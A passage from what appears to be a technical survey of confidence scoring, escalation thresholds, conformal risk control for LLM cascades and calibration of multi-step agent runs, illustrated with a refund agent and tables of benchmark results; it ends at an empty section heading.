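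AUQ raised the ordinary agent's success rate from 63.6% to 74.3% on ALFWorld and from 29.3% to 42.9% on WebShop. Sampling several answers and taking the most common one reached 69.5% and 37.1%, so extra computation explains part of the gain. Keeping the doubts in memory without reflecting on them reached only 65.7% and 31.4%. The paper reports that AUQ corrected 14.3% of the ordinary agent's failures and turned 3.6% of its successes into failures. These figures make sense only as shares of all ALFWorld tasks, where their difference equals the gain of 10.7 points.

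Reflection often raised the agent's confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones, partly because successful runs already started with high confidence. Reflection can therefore push the agent's confidence in a bad plan above the threshold.

*Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026) proposes the most general controller. The controller keeps a running estimate of the log-odds that the current answer is right. For each option, such as more votes, another check, a revision or a split into subtasks, it estimates how much the log-odds would rise per model call. It takes the best option and repeats until the budget runs out or no option is worth the model calls it needs. If the final log-odds are too low, it abstains or passes the case to a stronger system.

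In Aksu's main example, a solver is right 55% of the time and a check is six times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. The first check adds about 0.64 to the log-odds per call, compared with 0.05 for extra votes, so the controller starts with checks. Two checks bring reliability to 97.8% at an average of 7.4 calls, while five votes reach 59.1%. These results come from a simulation in which checks err independently, as the Odds Law assumes, so real checks would probably add less.

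None of the three has shown in tests that it can combine all four abilities:

| System | Confidence | Checking | Passing cases on | Looking things up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROUR | Uncertainty over the next action | Partly: facts, proposed inputs and progress | No, it only asks the user for details | Yes, with tools that can't change records |
| AUQ | Stated confidence | The same model reconsiders | No | Its own history, and more searches in research tasks |
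| Maestro Order | Calibrated log-odds | Yes, in simulation | Planned, to a stronger system | Only sketched |

### The case for simple thresholds

A routing threshold is a single number that a manager can read, an auditor can test and an engineer can change quickly. Computing the confidence score from token probabilities takes very little extra compute. If a company has recorded what both models would have done on past cases, it can replay those cases at any other threshold and see what would have changed. A learned controller needs more data, and its decisions are harder to explain to a customer who complains.

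Thresholds also perform well when the only choice is between two models. Bouchard compared plain token-probability scores with scores trained to predict the gain from escalating, which should in theory be better. These are the accuracy gains of two-model cascades over the best single model, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Best plain score | Best score trained on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 3.93 | 3.89 |
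| TriviaQA | 6.50 | 7.20 |
| MATH | 2.81 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 8.22 | 7.79 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 7.09 | 7.32 |

This comparison slightly favors the plain scores, because the best was picked from five plain scores but from only two scores trained on the gain. Even so, a developer would lose little by starting with a plain threshold.

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) found much the same in educational assessment. A cascade of a small and a large Claude model escalated 7% of decisions and was nearly as accurate as always using the large model. An escalation threshold is useful only if the small model is less accurate on the cases it escalates and the large model does better on them. Both were true in the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, where the small model agreed with human graders much less on the cases it escalated.

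Neither condition is guaranteed. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found the same near-zero token entropy for right and wrong answers, so no entropy threshold can separate them. In *JevCascade* (2026), cascades of small models usually saved computation, but their confidence rule didn't beat random escalation on every dataset. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test that runs both models on a small labelled sample, simulates the cascade at each threshold, and compares it with random escalation at the same dollar cost. If the cascade does no better than random escalation, the confidence score isn't helping to choose what to escalate.

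Lin and colleagues show that a threshold on risk is the best possible rule when the advantage of intervening always rises with the risk of failure. This condition holds when the only alternative to answering is to abstain at a fixed penalty. It is also a reasonable approximation when the refund agent chooses which model drafts a reply. It fails when some mistakes cannot be undone, so before an irreversible payment, the shop should compare what a search, a question to the customer and a handover would each change.

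## Setting the thresholds of a whole cascade together

A refund agent that decides some requests from memory and searches for the rest needs two confidence thresholds. If the shop tries many pairs on past requests and keeps the one that looks best, the error rate on new requests may be higher than it expects. Statistical methods can choose thresholds with a provable limit on errors. The basic method sets one threshold, and newer ones set all the thresholds in a short cascade.

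### One threshold with a guaranteed limit

Conformal risk control uses labelled examples to set a threshold so that an error rate provably stays below a chosen level. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, gave the method its general form. The user defines a loss for each case and a limit α on the average loss. The method then picks the least cautious threshold that satisfies

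(total loss on the n examples + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest loss that one case can have.

Suppose the shop knows the right decision for 199 past requests and wants the agent to act wrongly on at most 5% of all requests. The loss is 1 if the agent acts on a wrong decision and 0 otherwise, including when it passes the request to a person. The condition becomes (errors + 1) / 200 ≤ 0.05, so the agent may make at most nine errors on the past requests. The shop lowers the threshold as far as it can without causing a tenth error. The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the agent gets the next request wrong. Hao and colleagues use the same formula to set the cut-off for their sets of models.

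The guarantee assumes that new requests resemble the examples, a condition called exchangeability. If someone shuffled the 199 old requests and the new one together, each of the 200 must be equally likely to be the new one. The expected loss on the new request is then the average over all 200, which the formula keeps at or below 5%. The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated. If they are poor, the shop needs a stricter threshold, which lowers coverage, but the expected loss still stays within the limit.

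The limit holds on average over many possible sets of examples, but not for every one. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues allowed an image model to miss 10% of the pixels in gut polyps. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many of the splits must have gone over 10%. A shop with only one set of examples may prefer a method that makes its own threshold very likely to meet the limit.

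The proof also requires that more caution never increases the loss on any case. A single threshold meets this condition when the shop counts errors over all requests, but not when it measures the error rate among accepted decisions. If the agent accepts 100 decisions, four of them wrong, and a stricter threshold removes 40 right ones, the rate rises from 4% to 6.7%. In a cascade, even the rate over all requests can rise, because a stricter first threshold may trigger a search on a request the agent had right from memory, and the search may mislead it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the true loss can be almost as bad as possible, whatever limit the user chose.

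*Learn then Test* (2021) avoids the problem by testing each threshold setting separately. It starts from the hypothesis that a setting's error rate is above the limit and keeps the setting only if a test on labelled data rejects that hypothesis. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) applies such tests to combinations of thresholds, as a cascade requires.

### How the first stage changes the second stage's error rate

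Testing each stage of a cascade on its own gives the wrong error rate for the cascade, because the retrieval stage gets only the queries that failed the first threshold. Suppose a system receives 1,000 queries. It answers 600 of them directly, and 3% of those answers are wrong. It then runs retrieval on the other 400 and accepts 300 more answers. The retrieval stage had a 5% error rate when tested on all kinds of queries, but 12% of the answers it accepts in the cascade are wrong because the queries that reach it are harder.

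| Stage | Accepted answers | Error rate in separate tests | Expected errors | Error rate in the cascade | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 600 | 3% | 18 | 3% | 18 |
| Retrieval | 300 | 5% | 15 | 12% | 36 |
| Whole system | 900 | 3.7% | 33 | 6% | 54 |

The separate tests suggest that 3.7% of accepted answers are wrong, but the true rate is 6%. A guarantee for one stage can mislead in the same way. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that its certificate for a cheap model's answers doesn't cover the error of the whole system.

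A developer can fix this by setting the first threshold, then setting the second using only the examples that get past the first. This is valid but can be too strict. If the limit is 6%, the retrieval stage fails because its 12% exceeds the limit, even though the whole system meets it exactly.

### BalanceRAG

*BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests the two thresholds as a pair. For every labelled example, the model answers once from memory and once with four retrieved passages. Each answer gets an uncertainty score, by default the semantic entropy of 20 sampled answers. A pair of thresholds (t₁, t₂) defines a complete cascade, where t₁ is the highest uncertainty the cascade accepts in an answer from memory and t₂ is the highest it accepts in an answer with retrieved passages.

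The method lays out a grid of such pairs. Since both answers to every example already exist, it can replay the cascade for each pair without running the model again. It counts the accepted answers M and the wrong ones among them K, and calculates

p = P(Binomial(M, α) ≤ K)

This is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly at the limit α. Suppose the limit is 10% and a pair accepts 100 answers, five of them wrong. With a true rate of 10%, five or fewer errors would occur 5.8% of the time, and six or fewer 11.7% of the time. If the developer tolerates a 10% chance of certifying an unsafe pair, a pair with five errors passes and a pair with six fails. The counts cover both stages, so the test already accounts for the selection effect.

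With 400 pairs on the grid, some unsafe ones would pass by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 10% by 400. A pair that accepts 100 answers could then pass only if none of them were wrong.

Jia and colleagues lose much less by reusing this error budget. They first put the whole 10% on one promising pair, which they choose using a separate part of the labelled data. If it passes, its budget moves to the two slightly looser neighbouring pairs, 5% each. If both of those pass, the next three pairs get 3.3% each, and so on. A pair that fails keeps its budget. Certifying a safe pair isn't a mistake, so it uses up none of the budget. At any moment, the budgets of the uncertified pairs add up to no more than 10%, which limits the chance that an unsafe pair ever passes.

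Finally, the method picks the certified pair that accepts the most examples. The guarantee still holds after this choice because it covers all certified pairs at once. With a probability of at least 90%, every certified pair has a true error rate among accepted answers within the limit.

The experiments, from May 2026, used eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three question-answering datasets. Half of each dataset served for setting thresholds and half for testing. One comparison used Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, with a limit of 10% and 500 random splits:

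| Method for choosing the pair | Error among accepted answers | Coverage | Splits within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most coverage with observed error below 10% | 10.2% | 81.2% | 40.2% |
| Bonferroni correction | 7.8% | 51.9% | 100% |
| BalanceRAG | 8.9% | 71.8% | 94.2% |

The top row shows the result of tuning thresholds on past cases without any statistical margin. The system appears to meet the error limit on those cases but exceeds it on new cases more often than not. BalanceRAG's guarantee holds, but its coverage is about nine points lower. The quality of the uncertainty score mainly affected coverage. With Qwen2.5-7B, the error rate stayed near the limit for five different scores, while coverage at the 10% limit ranged from 70% to 84%.

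It is less clear that the cascade is worth having. Jia and colleagues also counted how many right answers each system accepted within the same limit. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset and limit | Memory only | Always search | Thresholds set stage by stage | BalanceRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 11% | 1,780 | 2,036 | 1,849 | 2,288 |
| SQuAD v2, 11% | None certified | 1,803 | None certified | 1,784 |
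| Natural Questions, 15% | 158 | 734 | 698 | 709 |

Setting the thresholds together beat setting them stage by stage in all three rows. But always searching, with a single threshold, kept more correct answers in every comparison on SQuAD v2 and nearly every one on Natural Questions. It also did better on TriviaQA with the two newest models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B.

The remaining advantage is fewer searches. At a limit of 12%, Llama-3.1-8B answered 51% of the trivia questions from memory, but only 8% of those in SQuAD v2. The reported savings leave out the 20 samples behind each uncertainty score, which may well take more compute than the searches they avoid.

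BalanceRAG can also limit how often the system searches. Each pair of thresholds must then pass two tests, one for errors and one for searches. However, the results suggest that the limit counts only searches that lead to an accepted answer. With Llama-3.2-3B and a limit of 20%, the system accepted 53% of direct answers. It must have searched on the other 47%, because it never abstains without searching first.

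All these limits apply to errors as the grader defines them. When answers were graded by similarity to the reference answer, Llama-3.1-8B got 20% of trivia questions wrong from memory and 15% wrong with search. When another model graded the answers, the figures were 13% and 27%, so the choice of grader changed which stage did better. If a shop labels a refund as right whenever the customer doesn't complain, the guarantee would limit the rate of complaints, and wrong refunds that drew no complaint wouldn't count as errors.

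### The same idea for a model judge

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* applies jointly set thresholds to a model that grades answers. Here an error is a wrong verdict, and the limit applies to the error rate among the verdicts the system accepts. In the main tests, four open judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters graded answers to questions from four datasets. With Qwen3-8B as the judge and a limit of 20%, searching raised coverage from 7% to 82% on Natural Questions and from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts.

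Those headline figures are not corrected for testing many pairs. Each pair passes or fails on its own, and the system then uses the passing pair with the most coverage. Average error stayed within the limit in every configuration, which is reassuring but weaker than a guarantee that the chosen pair stays within it 95% of the time. A Bonferroni correction provides that guarantee, but it reduced coverage at the same limit from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. Coverage barely changed on the two easier datasets. The correction is very cautious because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same cases, and reusing the budget as BalanceRAG does would probably recover some of the lost coverage.

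Further tests in the paper measured how much of the gain comes from the search results. Asking the judge to check its own verdict raised coverage on HotpotQA only from 5% to 7%. Running the search prompt without any search results raised coverage to 57%, compared with 74% when the results were included. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from a prompt that produces more useful confidence scores, which fits Kim and Kang's finding that the prompt changes how scores rank answers.

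### Dividing an error budget between stages

A test of the whole system doesn't show which stage causes the errors. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (CompCRC; Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts each stage's accepted errors as a share of all queries, so the stages' rates can be added. In the example with 1,000 queries, the direct stage contributes 18 errors, or 1.8%, and the retrieval stage 36, or 3.6%. At most one stage accepts each query, so the system's rate is exactly 1.8% + 3.6% = 5.4%. The stages' error rates among their own accepted answers, 3% and 12%, can't be added this way.

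A developer with a total budget of 6% could give 2% to the direct stage and 4% to retrieval. Each stage passes if

(errors accepted at this stage + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the stage's share of the budget

where n is the number of labelled queries in its test. If every stage passes, the system's expected rate is within the total. The addition doesn't require the stages to fail independently, unlike the Odds Law for repeated checks. Sun and colleagues build candidate cascades on one set of labelled questions, choose between them on a second set by cost and accuracy, and test the stages on further questions that played no part in either step.

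The CompCRC experiments, from November 2026, used a cascade of Llama-3.2-3B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-14B. Compared with a method that certifies one threshold for the whole system, CompCRC had a rate of accepted errors 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points lower. Its accuracy was 0.7 to 2.0 points higher, a difference of two to six questions out of the 300 tested per dataset. Its cost was 30% lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, but 7% higher on MMLU.

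All of these comparisons use a budget of 45%, so nearly half of all questions could end in a wrong accepted answer. The actual rates were 17% on MMLU, 24% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and 35% on HellaSwag. The smallest budgets at which the cascade passed were 35%, 30% and 40%. On MMLU, the smallest model alone was wrong only 25% of the time, so a developer could have met the 45% limit without a cascade. The middle model alone was both more accurate and cheaper than the certified cascade on all three datasets:

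| Dataset | Cascade: accuracy | Cascade: relative cost | GLM-4-9B alone: accuracy | GLM-4-9B alone: relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.3% | 1.29 | 85.0% | 1.10 |
| GSM8K | 75.3% | 1.11 | 86.7% | 1.05 |
| HellaSwag | 65.0% | 1.11 | 69.3% | 1.07 |

Dividing the budget does help locate problems, since it shows which stage exceeded its share. At a budget of 25% on GSM8K, the cascade failed by a single wrong answer because the last stage came out at 3.12% against a share of 3.07%, even though the three stages' figures added up to only 18.2%. But a test of the whole system would have let the other stages' unused budget cover that error.

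The definition of an accepted error also leaves out some wrong answers. If no stage accepts a query, the system still returns the answer with the highest confidence, but that answer never counts as an error, even if it is wrong. This happened for only three of the 900 test questions, so it hardly affected the results. But if a cascade fails its tests, a fallback system replaces it, and none of the fallback's wrong answers count either, so the limit holds by definition however many wrong answers users receive.

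On MMLU, the stages' figures added up to 40.6% in the certification tests, but the error rate on the final test questions was 16.7%. With several hundred questions in each set, a 24-point gap is far too large to be chance. The questions, or how the models handled them, must have differed between the two sets, which violates an assumption of the guarantee. This time the difference made the system look worse in certification than in the final test.

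### What the guarantees cover

These methods integrate the stages of a cascade. BalanceRAG's test for errors uses only two counts from the finished cascade, so it would work the same way if one stage were a stronger model or included a verifier. The shop would need to replay every stage on labelled cases, but it wouldn't need scores that mean the same thing at every stage or components that fail independently.

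Setting more thresholds requires more labeled examples, but not prohibitively many. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that, for a related method, the amount by which the error exceeds the limit grows roughly with √(log m / n), where m is the number of threshold settings and n is the number of examples. Two thresholds with 20 values each give 400 settings, and ten thresholds give about ten trillion. Log m is then five times larger, so five times as many examples would keep the excess about the same. Trying ten trillion settings is harder than collecting the extra labels, and Jia and colleagues expect longer workflows to need a better search method.

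The promised error rate is also an average over all cases. If the refund agent is wrong on 2% of 900 ordinary requests and 32% of 100 warranty requests, its overall error rate is 5%. A shop that cares about warranty requests would have to test them separately.

A change in the data can break the guarantee completely. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) set thresholds for models that classify network traffic, so that the set of labels they returned would contain the correct one 90% of the time. On traffic from another dataset, Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3 8B still ranked the correct label first in 77% to 78% of cases, but their sets never contained it. Their confidence had dropped, so the old threshold excluded even their correct answers. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that limits on false statements often failed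 when the labelled examples came from a different source.

Smaller changes may do little harm. When *CARE* (2026) applied thresholds for medical summaries from one dataset to another, the rate of violations stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. The original thresholds were cautious, which left room for the change. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* repeated its web searches after three months, when fewer than half of the pages were the same, and the old thresholds still kept errors within the limit. These results don't restore the formal guarantee, but they suggest that a team can leave a margin and recheck its thresholds periodically instead of after every small change.

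Thresholds are harder to set for an agent because its actions change the data. In BalanceRAG, both answers to a question exist before anyone chooses a threshold, so the choice can't alter them. In a longer run, a looser threshold for acting may lead the refund agent to open a return before it has read the warranty page. What it sees after that differs from the labelled runs, so the shop can't use those runs to work out how the new threshold would have performed.

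Other agents can cause a similar change. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) set thresholds for models that answered alone, so that their sets of possible answers contained the right one 90% of the time. When the models first read answers from other agents that were all wrong, their sets contained the right answer only 74% of the time. The questions were the same, so a monitor that checked only for unusual questions would have missed the drop.

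Researchers have started to extend the methods to agents. *CORA* (2026) limits how often a phone-operating agent carries out harmful actions, and *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) includes the risks of retrieval and tool use in the loss for a whole run. Sun and colleagues list changing data and queries that depend on earlier ones as future work, and Jia and colleagues list agents. For now, the refund shop could use joint thresholds for the eligibility decision, which is one question with a fixed series of stages. It would need other safeguards for later steps, including the payment.

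## Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated task

A refund takes several steps, and the shop needs the whole sequence to end in the right payment. If the agent has a confidence score for each step, the simplest way to score the whole task is to multiply those scores. The product can be badly wrong even when every step's score is perfectly calibrated, as Lin and colleagues show with a coin example.

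### The coin example

Suppose a task has two steps that must both succeed, and one toss of a fair coin decides both outcomes. Each step succeeds half the time, so a constant confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each, and multiplying the two scores gives the task a confidence of 0.25. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task never succeeds. The step scores are identical in the two cases, so no formula that uses only those scores can give the correct probability of task success in both.

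For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their outcomes,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If the refund agent picks the right order 90% of the time and the right amount 90% of the time, and these successes have a correlation of 0.5, it gets both right in 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 85.5% of cases, rather than the 81% expected if they were independent.

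For two steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the product is 81%, which is close to the true rate because that must lie between 80% and 90% whatever the correlation. The range widens quickly as steps are added. For ten such steps, the product is 35%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

Guarantees for individual steps also weaken over a whole task. If a threshold keeps the error rate at each step below 2%, but we don't know how the errors are linked, we can only guarantee that the chance of at least one error in a 20-step run is below 20 × 2% = 40%.

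### The product that is exact

Multiplication does work with a different set of numbers. Let qₜ be the chance that step t succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded. The reliability of a run with T steps, R, is then exactly

R = q₁ · q₂ · … · q_T

Here are 200 invented refunds that match the example above:

| | Right amount | Wrong amount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right order | 171 | 9 | 180 |
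| Wrong order | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The agent gets the amount right in 90% of all cases, but in 95% (171 of 180) of the cases where it picked the right order. It picks the right order 90% of the time, so the probability that it gets both right is exactly 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A score for the amount step that is calibrated on all runs estimates the 90% rate, but this calculation should use the 95% rate.

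A developer could estimate these conditional rates from labelled runs, but runs without a mistake soon become scarce. If each step succeeds 90% of the time when all earlier steps were correct, only about 135 of 1,000 runs reach step 20 without a mistake.

Lin and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the ordinary product can be from the truth:

|R − p₁p₂…p_T| ≤ Σₖ |qₖ − pₖ|, summed from k = 2 to T

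qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ · √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) · √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁)

Rₖ₋₁ is the probability that the first k − 1 steps all succeed, and ρₖ is the correlation between step k succeeding and all earlier steps succeeding. For the refunds, the second line equals 0.5 × 0.3 × √(0.1/0.9) = 0.05, which is the gap between 95% and 90%.

The last square root grows as clean runs become rarer. With a 90% success rate per step, it is 0.33 after one step and about 2.5 after 19, so a weak correlation can produce a large gap late in a run. The limit also adds up the gaps from every step. For 20 steps with a success rate of about 90%, it exceeds 1 once the correlations reach roughly 0.13. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the limit is then uninformative.

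### What counts as a failed step

In the coin example, a step succeeds if it achieves its own immediate goal. A stricter definition would count a step as successful only if the whole task can still succeed afterwards. When the two steps need opposite sides of the coin, the task can never succeed. The first step therefore always fails under the stricter definition, and a confidence of 0.5 is no longer calibrated.

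The stricter definition removes only half of the problem, although Lin and colleagues write that it removes all of it. When both steps need heads, each still succeeds half the time, and the product is still 0.25 instead of 0.5. The definition is also hard to apply, because someone would have to know during the run whether the task can still succeed, which is what the confidence score was meant to estimate.

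The formulas also assume that a failed step is final. An agent that picks the wrong order and corrects it before paying has failed at a step but can still complete the task. A model by Tran-Truong and Le (2026), which Lin and colleagues describe, allows for such repairs by treating a run as a series of moves between states. The chances of eventual success are

r = (I − Q)⁻¹ b

where I is the identity matrix, Q holds the chances of moving between unfinished states, b holds the chance of going straight to success from each state, and r holds the chance of eventual success from each.

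Suppose an agent working normally completes the refund 70% of the time, makes a fixable mistake 20% of the time and fails for good 10% of the time. After a fixable mistake, it returns to working normally half the time and otherwise fails. Its chance of success is then r = 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 × r, which gives 78%. If every mistake were final, the chance would be 70%.

Positive correlation between steps also cannot explain why agents are usually overconfident. When mistakes make later mistakes more likely, multiplying the steps' true success rates underestimates the task's success rate. The overconfidence must therefore come mainly from the step scores themselves.

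### Measured correlations

In one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered chains of four unrelated questions and stated its confidence in each answer. The questions in a chain either shared one context or each had a fresh one, with 150 chains in each condition. A chain succeeded only if all four answers were right.

| Questions | Context | Correlation of errors | Successful chains | ECE of single answers | ECE of the product |
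|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Shared | 0.089 | 42.0% | 0.175 | 0.420 |
| GSM8K | Separate | 0.000 | 38.0% | 0.184 | 0.528 |
| TriviaQA | Shared | 0.001 | 29.3% | 0.159 | 0.361 |
| TriviaQA | Separate | 0.019 | 28.7% | 0.203 | 0.466 |

Only the 0.089 differed detectably from zero, and only just. The low values are unsurprising, since no question depended on the answer to another.

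In the mathematics chains with a shared context, most of the error came from overconfident scores. The product of the stated scores averaged 0.840, the product of the model's actual accuracies was 0.372, and the chains succeeded 42.0% of the time. Overconfidence therefore raised the estimate by 0.468, while ignoring the correlation between answers lowered it by only 0.048. A small model trained on five summaries of each chain's scores, such as their mean and minimum, cut the ECE to between 0.039 and 0.175 across the four conditions. It did not model any link between the answers, so most of the error it corrected was overconfidence in single answers.

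Links between steps matter more in ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, where each action changes what the agent can do next. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B played 134 games several times each, with up to 50 steps per run. A built-in planner calculated how far the agent was from its goal, which made it possible to label every step. Comparing runs of the same game kept differences in difficulty from looking like links between steps. These are the correlations between a right step and a clean run so far:

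| A step counts as right if | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't take the agent further from the goal | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| The game allows the action | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| It takes the agent closer to the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a right step. Under the top row's definition, about 96% of steps are right, which leaves little variation to measure, and Llama's 0.021 could be zero.

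Even a correlation this weak adds up over many steps. Under the same definition, Qwen's first 20 steps were all correct 62% of the time, while multiplying the steps' separate success rates gives 49%. Over 50 steps, the figures were 27% and 14%. The gap was about 13 percentage points at both lengths, but the theoretical limit on it grew from 23 points to 76.

In the same runs, both agents got back to their earlier distance from the goal about 60% of the time after their first mistake, but only 10% of Qwen's runs with a mistake and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents used up their steps undoing the damage. The games with mistakes may also have been harder to begin with. The agents gave little warning, since their average confidence in their first mistaken action was about 0.85.

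### Simple scores for a whole run

Instead of multiplying, one can estimate the success of the whole run directly. According to Lin and colleagues, Oh and colleagues (2026) gave the first general formulation of uncertainty for agents. This formulation separates uncertainty about the agent's own actions from uncertainty about what tools and users return. Oh and colleagues also compared three families of estimators and analysed four difficulties specific to agents, using numerical tests on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench.

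A standard formula for entropy makes a similar split. With aₜ for the action at step t, oₜ for what comes back and hₜ₋₁ for the history before that step,

total entropy = Σₜ [H(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) + H(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ)]

This sum is exact no matter how the steps are linked, but it doesn't give the chance of success. If the refund agent is equally likely to look up the order or the policy first, its entropy is high even though either choice is fine. An agent that always applies the wrong rule has low entropy.

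The estimators that need the least computation use one step's score or the average over all steps. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) tested several of these on runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The tasks came from SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software), EnterpriseOps-Gym (office work such as email and personnel records) and SkillsBench (long tasks with supplied instructions). Closed models often hide their token probabilities, so the researchers ran each action through a second model, Qwen-3.8 27B, and used its token probabilities instead. Each action's score was the geometric mean of these probabilities.

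| Score for the run | Software: ECE | Software: AUROC | Office: ECE | Office: AUROC | Long tasks: ECE | Long tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Last action | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Lowest | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.58 |

No choice works well everywhere. The last action's score looks well calibrated on software only because it stays close to 0.69 and the agents succeed 73% of the time. Its AUROC is slightly worse than chance, so, like the constant 0.70 for refunds, it doesn't separate successes from failures.

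### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

A run contains more information than its last or weakest step. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) proposes Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which computes 48 features from the token probabilities of a complete run. Some features describe how confidence changes from step to step or fluctuates within a step. Others describe the first and last steps, or the run's overall shape, such as its number of steps. A logistic regression, which extends Platt scaling from one score to many features, combines the features into a probability.

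The model learns its weights from labelled runs, and a reduced version sets many of those weights to zero. Zhang and colleagues chose a simple model because labelled runs are expensive. When trained on 100 to 400 runs, it had lower and less variable errors than neural networks trained on the raw probabilities.

The table compares reduced HTC with the average token probability of the last step. SimpleQA contains factual questions, GPQA graduate-level science questions, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) very hard expert questions.

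| Method | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC | GPQA: ECE | GPQA: AUROC | HLE: ECE | HLE: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| Last step after temperature scaling | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| HTC | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

On SimpleQA, temperature scaling alone achieves nearly the same ECE as HTC. HTC's higher AUROC on SimpleQA and GPQA is better evidence that the rest of the run contains useful information. Its very low ECE on HLE is less impressive because its Brier score of 0.090 suggests that the agent got only about one question in ten right, in which case a constant low score would also have been well calibrated.

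Transfer to new tasks was uneven. Here, "own" means a version of HTC trained on the test task itself:

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE | Own ECE | AUROC | Own AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| Seven datasets | GAIA | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

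HTC transferred well between the two sets of factual questions. Its ranking also transferred perfectly from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to HLE, but its probabilities were off by about 0.5. Recalibrating on a few labelled runs from the new task might fix that. On GAIA, which tests general assistants on planning and tool use, training on seven other datasets gave better calibration than training on GAIA itself, but a worse ranking. Developers who want to send the riskiest runs to a person would therefore still be better off with labels from their own task.

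### UProp

HTC looks at one run, so it can't directly measure what would have happened if an earlier decision had gone differently. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, try to estimate this. They split the uncertainty about a decision yₜ into a part that belongs to the decision itself and a part inherited from earlier ones:

H(yₜ) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + I(yₜ; y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The second term, the mutual information, measures how much knowing the earlier decisions reduces the uncertainty about this one. It is the same kind of quantity as PROUR's disagreement between interpretations, with earlier decisions in place of interpretations. For example, the refund agent might treat the crackle as a fault in half its runs and always pay, and treat it as a change of mind in the other half and always refuse. The decision to pay or refuse then looks certain within each run, and all the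 uncertainty about it is inherited from the earlier decision.

Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would mean exploring every possible sequence of decisions, so UProp estimates it from how much the alternatives at earlier steps differed from the decision taken. By default, it samples ten complete runs, with ten possible decisions at each step. The estimate is rough because the probabilities of the current decision cancel out of the formula. If the agent could search for "crackling headphones" or "audio fault" and find the same page either way, UProp would still count the difference between the searches as inherited uncertainty.

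The method nevertheless improved the ranking somewhat. On tasks in a Linux system, its AUROC averaged 0.771 over five models, compared with 0.748 for the best simple average of step uncertainties. On StrategyQA, whose questions need several facts, it averaged 0.628, compared with 0.593. Leaving out the inherited part lowered AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 points. The models, including GPT-4.1 Nano and DeepSeek-V3, are now old.

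UProp needs no labelled runs, so a developer can apply it to a new task without retraining. But it outputs an uncertainty rather than a probability, so using it as a confidence score would still require labels. It also takes a lot of sampling, about 1,000 decisions for a ten-step task, and the shop can't repeat a real refund ten times to measure how often it succeeds.

### Confidence Reasoning Graphs

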